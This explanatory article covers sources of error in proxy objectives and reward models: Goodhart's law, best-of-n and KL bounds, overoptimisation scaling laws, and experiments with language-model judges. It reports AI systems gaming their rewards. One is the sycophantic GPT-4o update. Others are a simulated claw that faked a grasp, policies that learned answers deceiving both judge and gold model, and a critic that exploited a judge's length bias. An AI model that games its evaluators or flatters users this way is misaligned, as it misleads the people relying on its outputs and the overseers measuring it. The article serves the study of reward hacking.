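# Sources of error in proxy objectives: compute limits, evaluation cost, measurement noise and distribution shift

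## What is a proxy objective, and how is its error measured?

A proxy objective is a measurable score that people optimise in place of something they want but cannot measure directly or cannot measure often. Machine learning depends on such scores because a training algorithm needs a number to increase, and aims such as a helpful answer or a good education do not supply one. A score can track an aim closely in ordinary cases but diverge from it in the cases that score highest. The economist Charles Goodhart described a pattern of this kind in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Dan Hendrycks, in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), objects that the short form makes the failure sound all-or-nothing, when some proxies withstand much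 more optimisation pressure than others.

A proxy can depart from the true objective because its designers chose the wrong thing to measure. Even when they choose a good measure, it departs for four main reasons. The model that computes the score may be too small. Checking a candidate may take so many resources that few checks are done. Measurements may be noisy. Finally, changes in the candidates, the world or the objective, or the actions of an adversary, may change what gets a high score.

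Let V be the true value of a candidate, meaning how well it meets the designers' goals, and let U be its proxy score. The proxy error is the difference, X = U − V. If X is positive, the proxy score is higher than the candidate's true value.

In a well-known case from 1902, Hanoi's new sewers had filled with rats and plague threatened, so the French colonial administration offered a bounty for each rat killed, with the tail as evidence. Hendrycks recounts that some people began breeding rats for their tails, while others cut off the tail and released the rat, which could then breed again. Suppose residents hand in 1,000 tails in a week, and 400 of them come from farmed or released rats. Then U is 1,000, V (wild rats removed from the city) is 600, and X is 400. As more people learn these tricks, U rises without any increase in V.

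Language-model training has produced similar cases. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Here V is how well an answer serves the user, and U depends partly on whether the user liked it, so an agreeable reply to somebody with a bad plan has a large positive X. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The checks before release missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of trial users seemed to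 like the model, although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

### From comparisons to an optimised policy

People can give a thumbs-up quickly, but carefully judging whether an answer is accurate takes longer, and training needs scores for far more outputs than people can read. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI describes the usual solution, which is to train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer, and to use its predictions as the proxy.

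The work starts with comparisons. For a given prompt, a labeller looks at two outputs and marks the better one. The labeller may be a person, an automatic check or another language model. The developers then fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number r. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a test suite for reward models, give the standard way to connect these numbers with the labels, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

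P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The predicted probability that one output is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum being averaged if the reward model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below.

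Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the probabilities, and the comparisons can't determine where zero is on the scale. X therefore has a definite size only once U and V are on a common scale. An error that is the same for every candidate is harmless, because X affects the choice between two candidates only through how much it differs between them.

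The last step is to optimise the policy, which is the language model seen as a distribution over outputs for each prompt. There are two common ways:

- Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The model's weights stay as they were, and each answer costs n times as much to generate.
- Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

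Best-of-n is crude but hard to beat at small scale. OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, performed better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites in 64 attempts than in one.

### How far optimisation moves the policy

Both methods shift probability towards outputs with a high U, and the usual measure of the shift is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a starting policy p and an optimised policy q, it is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the outputs y that q produces, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If 1% of the starting policy's outputs fall in some set, and the optimised policy is made by discarding all other outputs, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

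For best-of-n the standard figure is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and it has a short derivation. Rank all outputs by proxy score, and let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that a given output beats. For a single random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which works out to the expression above. Best-of-4 comes to 0.6 nats, best-of-64 to 3.2, and reaching 10 nats takes an n of about 60,000. That logarithmic growth makes best-of-n suitable only for light optimisation. OpenAI reports reaching around 10 nats by reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarisation, before the true objective started to fall.

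Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, the policy can at most give the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation fails because the same output appears repeatedly among the n draws. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It should therefore be accurate for long free-form answers, where exact repeats are rare, and inaccurate for yes-or-no questions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists the formula as a bound.

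Reinforcement learning usually includes the divergence in its objective, which is to maximise the average of U minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting one. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(U/β) and rescales. Since U = V + X, an overrated output gains a factor of exp(X/β) that its true value does not justify. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their own reinforcement-learning runs. At that setting, an overrating of 0.1 would multiply an output's probability by about seven relative to that of an equally good output that the proxy scores correctly.

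### Average error and error at the chosen candidate

How much does a given proxy error cost? The answer depends on where the error sits, and the easy case is one in which it is small everywhere. Suppose that X lies between −ε and ε for every candidate. Let a be the candidate with the highest true value and b the one with the highest proxy score. Then:

- V(a) ≤ U(a) + ε, because the proxy underrates a by at most ε;
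- U(a) ≤ U(b), because b has the top proxy score;
- U(b) ≤ V(b) + ε, because the proxy overrates b by at most ε.

Combining the three inequalities gives V(a) ≤ V(b) + 2ε. Choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score therefore loses at most 2ε of true value, regardless of the number of candidates or how hard anyone searches. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the proxy is never off by more than 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1.

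The forum post *Bounding Goodhart's Law* derives a bound of this kind for policies that act over many steps, and notes that its conditions are stricter than necessary. Underrating a state does damage only if the best policy visits it, and overrating a state does damage only if the chosen policy visits it. Harmful overrating is harder to avoid, because optimisation steers the policy towards states that the proxy rates highly, including those it overrates. The post recommends letting the proxy err on the low side when no better information is available.

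A commenter on the post objected that a uniform bound on the error looks unrealistic in many settings. We might more plausibly know that the error is low on average over some set of ordinary plans, but a low average doesn't guarantee a low error on the plan a maximiser chooses.

Suppose a proxy scores 10,000 equally likely candidates. It scores 9,999 of them exactly, at values between 0 and 1, but gives the remaining one a score of 10 when its true value is 0. The mean error is 10/10,000, or 0.001, which would look excellent in a report of test results. Under best-of-n, however, the bad candidate is selected if it is drawn even once, since no other candidate scores above 1. A single draw misses it with probability 0.9999, so n draws all miss it with probability 0.9999^n. The table also assumes that the true values of the other candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

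| n | Chance of choosing the bad candidate | Average proxy score of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.86 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6.69 | 0.37 |

The proxy and its mean error are the same in every row. The search mostly finds better candidates up to about n = 100, but after that it mostly finds candidates that the proxy scores too highly, and at n = 10,000 the result is worse than a random pick. Researchers call this later stage, in which the proxy score rises while the true value falls, overoptimisation, and it also occurs in experiments with real reward models. The 2ε bound still holds here but isn't useful, because ε is 10 and the bound only guarantees a loss of at most 20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

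The commenter suggested fixing this with a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top slice of candidates instead of taking the very best. In this example, the top 1% contains 100 candidates, one of them bad, so the risk of picking a bad one stays at 1% however much computing power is available.

A guarantee between the two extremes needs only the average squared error and a limit on how far the policy moves. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model by its average squared error, s², on outputs of the starting policy p. For an optimised policy q, the coverage coefficient C is the average of q(y)/p(y) over the outputs that q produces. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under q is at most √(C·s²). If the policy is unchanged, C = 1 and the bound is s. In the example, s² is 100/10,000, or 0.01, and a policy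 that always returns the bad candidate has C = 10,000, so the bound is √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, which equals the policy's actual error.

Best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as likely as before, so C is at most n and the error term is at most √(n·s²). A hundredfold increase in n can therefore multiply the error term by ten. In the table, the average overrating (the proxy column minus the true column) is 0.1 at n = 100 and 6.3 at n = 10,000, against ceilings of 1 and 10. Huang and colleagues also proved that the true loss does grow as √(n·s²) in some cases, up to logarithmic factors. As a rough example, suppose one output in n has an error of size d and the rest have none. The average squared error is d²/n. Best-of-n has a good chance of drawing the faulty output, and the loss when it does can be about d, which equals √(n·s²). A low average error is thus compatible with a large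 loss precisely when the errors are rare and large.

### What developers measure in practice

Developers can calculate X only in constructed examples, because V is otherwise too hard to measure. They mostly report accuracy instead, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as agreement with the true reward in ranking pairs of outputs. Accuracy ignores how wrong the scores are. In the 10,000-candidate example, the proxy misorders only the 9,999 pairs that contain the bad candidate, out of roughly 50 million, so its accuracy would be 99.98%.

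Real reward models are much less accurate than that. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 of them on 1,865 prompts. Most prompts required the model to pick the one correct output among four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 84.1% overall but scored 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without a particular letter.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts best-of-n results well, but it is a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning results. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on other tasks. In reinforcement learning runs with 17 reward models, those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided that the reward model and the policy came from the same model family and that the training prompts matched. Where they did not match, results dropped sharply, and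 some top-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. The amount of optimisation may also partly explain the difference, because best-of-16 moves the policy by at most 1.8 nats, which keeps it close to its ordinary outputs.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed outputs can mislead, because in training it scores only outputs from the current policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared accuracy with policy regret, the amount by which the optimised policy falls short. It found a positive relation, and its results suggest that the relation may be strong even when the test outputs don't come from the model being optimised. The two positions are compatible, because a correlation across many reward models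 can help a developer choose among them without showing how much true value any one of them will lose under heavy optimisation.

The more direct test is to optimise a policy against the reward model and then examine the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap". *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the outcome also depends on the optimisation algorithm and on chance in the environment, so a poor policy does not prove that the reward model is poor. The test also requires some way to judge the policy. Experimenters who want exact values of X therefore often use a large reward model, called the gold reward model, as V and train smaller proxies to imitate it.

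### Classifying the errors

Hendrycks distinguishes three causes of proxy error. Structural errors arise when a simple metric leaves out things that people value. His example is YouTube's use of watch time to recommend videos, which led creators to use misleading titles and increasingly extreme content that held viewers but violated the site's own standards. Limits to supervision arise when the people or models giving feedback see too little, have too little time, make mistakes or lack computing power. Researchers once trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball by asking people to judge video clips, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be holding it. A second camera would have exposed this. Lack of adaptivity means that a proxy stays fixed while circumstances change, as when a bank keeps the same defences after robbers have learned to get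 past them. Updating the proxy helps, but it can also inflate scores, as when teaching to the test raises median scores without a matching gain in learning.

The other classification concerns what happens under selection. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for whatever noise the score contains, so the winner's true value tends to fall short of its score.
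- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the relation between proxy and goal differs from the one observed earlier, either because the proxy was too simple a model of the goal or because a different process operates there.
- Causal: an intervention aimed at raising the proxy changes the causal links that made it track the goal, as when a teacher alters grades and nobody learns more.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the fact that someone is selecting on the proxy.

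The four sources of error fit into both schemes, if not always neatly.

| Source of error | Kind of defect in Hendrycks | Variant in Manheim and Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy model is too small | Limits to supervision (computing power) | Extremal, through too simple a model |
| Checking a candidate costs too much | Limits to supervision (observations and time) | Extremal, through too few observations |
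| Measurements are noisy | Limits to supervision (perception and judgement) | Regressional |
| The candidates, the world, the objective or an adversary change | Lack of adaptivity | Extremal, causal or adversarial |

The table has no row for structural errors because they come mostly from the choice of what to measure. Hendrycks places adversaries in two categories, using the bank robbers to illustrate lack of adaptivity but treating inputs designed to fool a neural network under a separate heading. Noise can also fall into different categories. A wind gauge with random errors is a regressional problem, while one that reads too low in every storm beyond its design limit is an extremal problem, and averaging more readings from it would not help. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as the most fundamental of the four because any inexact metric produces it.

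## What goes wrong when the proxy model is too small?

Developers limit a learned proxy's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the computation used to train it, and the computation it may use to judge one output. If any of these is too small, the proxy gives similar scores to outputs that differ in true value, or ranks them wrongly. Learning theorists divide a learned model's error into three parts, one of which is approximation error, the error that even the best model in a limited family would make.

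The effects of parameter count and training computation are hard to separate in practice because developers usually train larger networks on more text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that parameter count alone is therefore an ambiguous measure of capability. If a reward model with 3 billion parameters beats one with 300 million, the extra parameters and the extra training may both have contributed. Reward models also differ in how much computation they use to judge an output. A conventional reward model reads each output only once, so it uses no more computation on an answer that is hard to assess than on an easy one of the same length. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning first and can use many times as much computation on a hard case.

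### Length as a substitute for quality

Training pushes a reward model towards features that reduce its loss, and the features a small network can compute most easily are crude. Suppose the longer output wins 65% of the training comparisons. A network that only counts words then gets 65% of them right. Doing much better might require checking facts or following an argument, which takes a more capable network.

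A crude feature may do little harm until somebody optimises it. Suppose the training outputs run from 50 to 200 words, and true value rises evenly from 0.25 to 1 over that range. Beyond 200 words readers lose patience, and by 600 words the value has fallen to 0. A proxy that divides the word count by 200 has zero error on every training output, but it gives a worthless 600-word answer a score of 3. A larger network trained on the same comparisons would have no 600-word answers to learn from either, although it may have learned something about padding from its earlier training on general text.

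Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured how much models of different sizes rely on length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the trained policy still implies a reward. The exp(U/β) rule for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives this reward as U = β·log(q(y)/p(y)), plus a constant for each prompt, where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of output y before and after training.

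Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and measured how much of the variation in log(q(y)/p(y)) the length of the summary explained. Length explained considerably more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the other two. At every size, it also explained more when a strong penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from simpler features, which can mislead it on unfamiliar outputs.

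The smallest model also overoptimised first. Its summaries, which GPT-4 judged against the dataset's reference summaries, began to get worse almost immediately under all three training objectives. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less, and under one objective it showed little or no overoptimisation.

This evidence is limited because the policy and the proxy are the same network in direct alignment, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a small proxy or a small policy caused the problem. Length doesn't fully explain the problem either. When Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, overoptimisation continued and may even have got worse.

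### The 2022 experiment

To vary the proxy's size on its own, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, kept the policy and the proxy apart. Human labels cost too much to collect in the numbers they needed, so a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned on answers written by people, produced pairs of answers to instruction prompts.
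2. The gold model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score always counted as better, so the labels contained no random noise.
3. Out of 100,000 such comparisons, 90,000 served to train each proxy and the rest to test it. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Two smaller ones did hardly better than chance, and the experimenters left them out.
4. The experimenters optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and recorded the proxy and gold scores along the way.

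The scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero, and the gold scores were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated answers, and a 12-million-parameter proxy selected among them. Out of 10 answers, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it selected a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it selected a definition of a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

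The gold model's scores for riddles are therefore questionable. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. The experiment measures how far a small model departs from a larger one, which may have its own errors.

### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the average gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to each method:

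- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain from optimisation, and β describes how quickly that gain declines as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both values depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. This β is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the KL penalty also written as β.

The formulas give the distance d beyond which further optimisation does harm. For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the score peaks at α²/4β. (α/2β is the distance at which the maximum occurs, although a caption in the paper describes it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that distance α − β log d equals β, so the peak score is βd.

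The table shows what happens if β halves from 0.5 to 0.25 while α stays at 1. These values are invented for illustration.

| Method | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 | 5.0 |

Under best-of-n, halving β always doubles the peak score, but reaching that peak requires a much larger n. Moving from 1 nat to 4, for example, means raising n from about 6 to about 150. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the ratio α/β is in an exponent, so a small error in β shifts the predicted peak a lot. If the true β is 0.25 and the estimate is 10% too low, the predicted distance to the peak is 56% too large. The 403-nat figure is therefore best taken as a warning against extrapolation.

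Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the formulas predict V better than they predict X.

Rafailov and colleagues applied the reinforcement-learning formula to direct alignment, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores, and it fitted well. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data don't show that the logarithmic form is the right one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits another formula, a function of the number of comparisons, to proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

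### Proxy size and policy size in 2022

As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly under both methods, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size reduced β by about the same amount. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for every proxy, so the whole advantage of the larger proxies comes from their lower β. In the formula, a small proxy starts out as well as a large one but fails sooner, and a developer who looked only at early training could miss the difference.

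Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. They attribute the shortfall in α mainly to selection for noise, and they attribute β mainly to outputs unlike those in the training comparisons, where the relations the proxy learned no longer hold. If this is right, a larger proxy is more robust on unfamiliar outputs. They also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on test comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of the mix of parameters and data that produced that loss, and found weak evidence for this.

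"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked, or the difference between proxy and gold scores. This was the paper's most surprising result, because a more capable policy might find the proxy's errors faster. The larger policy did start with a higher gold score and gain less from optimisation. The main comparison used a 12-million-parameter proxy, and the results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter one.

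One hypothesis in the paper is that reinforcement learning only reweights what the starting policy would already write. If so, a larger policy would imitate human answers more accurately without optimizing the proxy any more strongly. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, which is very weak evidence for a general rule, and they list a fuller study as future work. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold for models that could. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* compares their result with earlier work in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

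In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a given amount of optimisation, so a distance of 5 nats represents different amounts of optimisation for the two methods. The methods looked more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they thought this might depend on their training settings.

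### Larger proxies in later experiments

More recent work has also found that a larger proxy helps. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to read two stories and name the better one, using the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold model. They used the judges' choices to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which wrote new stories throughout training. They report quality as Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points normally means winning about 64% of comparisons.

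A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 with a judge of its own size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. A judge already larger than the policy can therefore still benefit from more parameters. In a fit to all the runs with judges of this type, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with about 136 more points. Raychev and colleagues caution that the fit summarises a sparse set of runs and does not forecast the effect of another doubling.

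Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found an effect in the same direction in school mathematics. The judges were general-purpose language models that had not been trained specifically as judges, and they were given a problem and a solution but no reference answer. Wang took the wrong answers that a judge would at first have rejected and measured the fraction it later accepted, the "fooled fraction". The table gives this fraction late in training for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

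| Family of judge | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.82 (3 billion) | 0.37 (7 billion) |
| Llama 3 | 0.83 (3 billion) | 0.67 (8 billion) |
| OLMo 2 | 0.99 (1 billion) | 0.85 (7 billion) |

In each family the larger judge did better, but the OLMo judge with 7 billion parameters did no better than the Qwen judge with 3 billion. Parameter count is therefore a useful guide only when comparing models of similar design and training. Even the best judge, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, once gave a score of 0.82 to a solution that was correct until its last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

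Over 150 steps with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of the policy's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. Wang did not see the early rise in true value that Gao and colleagues had found. Average test accuracy did not improve by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of a policy with a judge. When the reward was based on correct answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained about 5 points, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no clear gain, so the judges were not the only obstacle for the smaller policy.

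### Reward models that reason before scoring

Reward models can also use extra computation for each judgement. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes reward models that write out their reasoning before judging, and whose accuracy improves further with more computation. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that reasoning reward models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters averaged 72.4, 81.5 and 83.9 on a benchmark, compared with 69.5 for Nemotron-340B-Reward, a conventional reward model with 340 billion parameters.

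Reasoning seems to help most when an answer can be worked out. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 83.9 on mathematics, compared with 59.8 for Nemotron, but only 64.0 on ordinary chat, where Nemotron scored 71.2.

Another way to use computation is to sample several judgements and combine them. This averages out a model's random errors, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), voting over 8 judgements raised the score of a 27-billion-parameter reward model from 72.2 to 74.4 on a test of spotting mistakes. On a test of recognising correct answers, voting over 32 judgements raised its score only from 59.8 to 60.4, while letting it see a reference answer raised the score to 91.6.

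The two 2026 experiments on whether more accurate judges also train better policies gave conflicting results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with up to 14 billion parameters on labels from a gold model, gpt-oss-120b. Training policies against judges that gave a score directly reproduced the 2022 pattern of rising proxy scores and falling gold scores, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. Policies trained against reasoning judges reached high gold scores, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters did better than a direct one with 14 billion.

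The high gold scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to write answers that deceived the gold model as well as the judge. These answers also scored well on a public benchmark that uses a different language model as its judge. A gold reward model can stand in for true value only until the policy finds its weaknesses, and the 2022 design provides no way to detect when that happens.

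Raychev and colleagues got the opposite result in creative writing. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered directly at every size, but the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched pairs, by an average of 126 Elo points at the peak. Policies trained with reasoning judges then lost 130 points by the end of training, while those trained with direct judges lost 60. The most accurate reasoning judge also did not train the best policy. A version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. These results are evidence against the 2022 suspicion that performance on test comparisons would be enough to predict robustness.

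Differences in how the judges were trained may explain part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold model's written reasoning, and found that step essential. Raychev and colleagues gave their reasoning judges only the final verdicts. They hypothesize that a judge could therefore have learned arguments that led to the right verdict on familiar stories but failed on new ones.

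Direct judges may also have had an advantage because the gold model of Raychev and colleagues, itself a direct judge from the same model family, shared their preferences. When a different, larger judge compared outputs from the two kinds of policy, those trained by direct judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show that either kind was better. Policies with high gold ratings also tended to produce monotonous writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy under a direct judge had the same opening line.

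Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. Because of these compute demands, they limited reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters, while direct judges went up to 14 billion. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade a judge's size against its reasoning.

### Judges weaker than the policy

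A proxy can be large in absolute terms and still be weaker than the policy it judges, as when developers use one generation of models to train the next. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, studies this situation with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy and a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The experimenters used the answers to measure V but withheld them from training.

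The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level, soon passed it and peaked at 72.6%. A judge can evidently train a policy to solve problems the judge cannot, at least for a time. After the peak, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less closely. When Kenton and colleagues replaced the judge with an even weaker one, the policy exploited it faster.

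To address this, Kenton and colleagues added a critic. The same policy, in a second role, argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge reads both sides before deciding. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer, which is useful when there are no correct answers to show when to stop training. But the critic also exploited the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its arguments grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer.

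Most experiments cannot show whether the judge's own weakness matters or its distance from the policy, because replacing the judge with a weaker one changes both. Wang separated the two by testing different combinations of policies and judges. The gap in the judge's favour was larger for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge than for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. If the gap determined how soon a policy could exploit its judge, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long as the larger one, but it was exploited about 3.5 times sooner.

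Across all 12 pairings, the depth of exploitation correlated at −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and at only −0.30 with the gap. The second correlation is consistent with no relation, but there were too few data to show that the two correlations differ. Each pairing had two to four training runs. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy did, so Wang's results provide little evidence about the situation that Kenton and colleagues studied.

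The newer evidence on policy size is mixed. Wang found no consistent difference between the two policies. Raychev and colleagues tested policies of different sizes with 4-billion-parameter judges. When the judge answered directly, larger policies did better throughout. When the judge reasoned first, the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their peak at the end, after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130.

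That looks like the effect Gao and colleagues expected but did not find. The comparison is inexact because they located their peaks by KL divergence rather than training steps, and a policy may move a different distance in each step. Still, their finding that a larger policy does not overoptimise more now seems specific to particular proxies and training methods.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

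*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single explanation for failures of this kind, the proxy compression hypothesis. What people want from an answer depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator reduces these to one score and loses information because it has limited capacity, sees limited context or checks only the final result. Different outputs therefore get the same score. For example, a weak judge may be unable to tell a valid proof from an invented argument. Wang and colleagues describe such outputs as belonging to one equivalence class.

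Optimisation also drives the policy into regions where the score is high but the true value is low, because high scores are easier to reach there. As developers retrain the evaluator and the policy in turn, the two adapt to each other in ways that can preserve the evaluator's blind spots. Length fits this account because it is simple enough to be retained when the objective is compressed into a small evaluator, and a policy can easily increase it.

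The hypothesis implies that a larger evaluator should lose less information and resist exploitation for longer, but experiments had already shown this in 2022. Wang and colleagues also expect exploitation to get worse as policies become more capable, which is a real prediction, but the evidence on policy size supports it only in some settings. They call the eventual fall in quality "a structural guarantee", which is too strong, because the largest model of Rafailov and colleagues showed little or no decline under one training objective. The hypothesis gives no clear forecast for reasoning judges. One might expect a judge that reasons to lose less information and so train better policies, but Wang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the results of Raychev and colleagues, in which the advantage often reversed, as consistent with their view.

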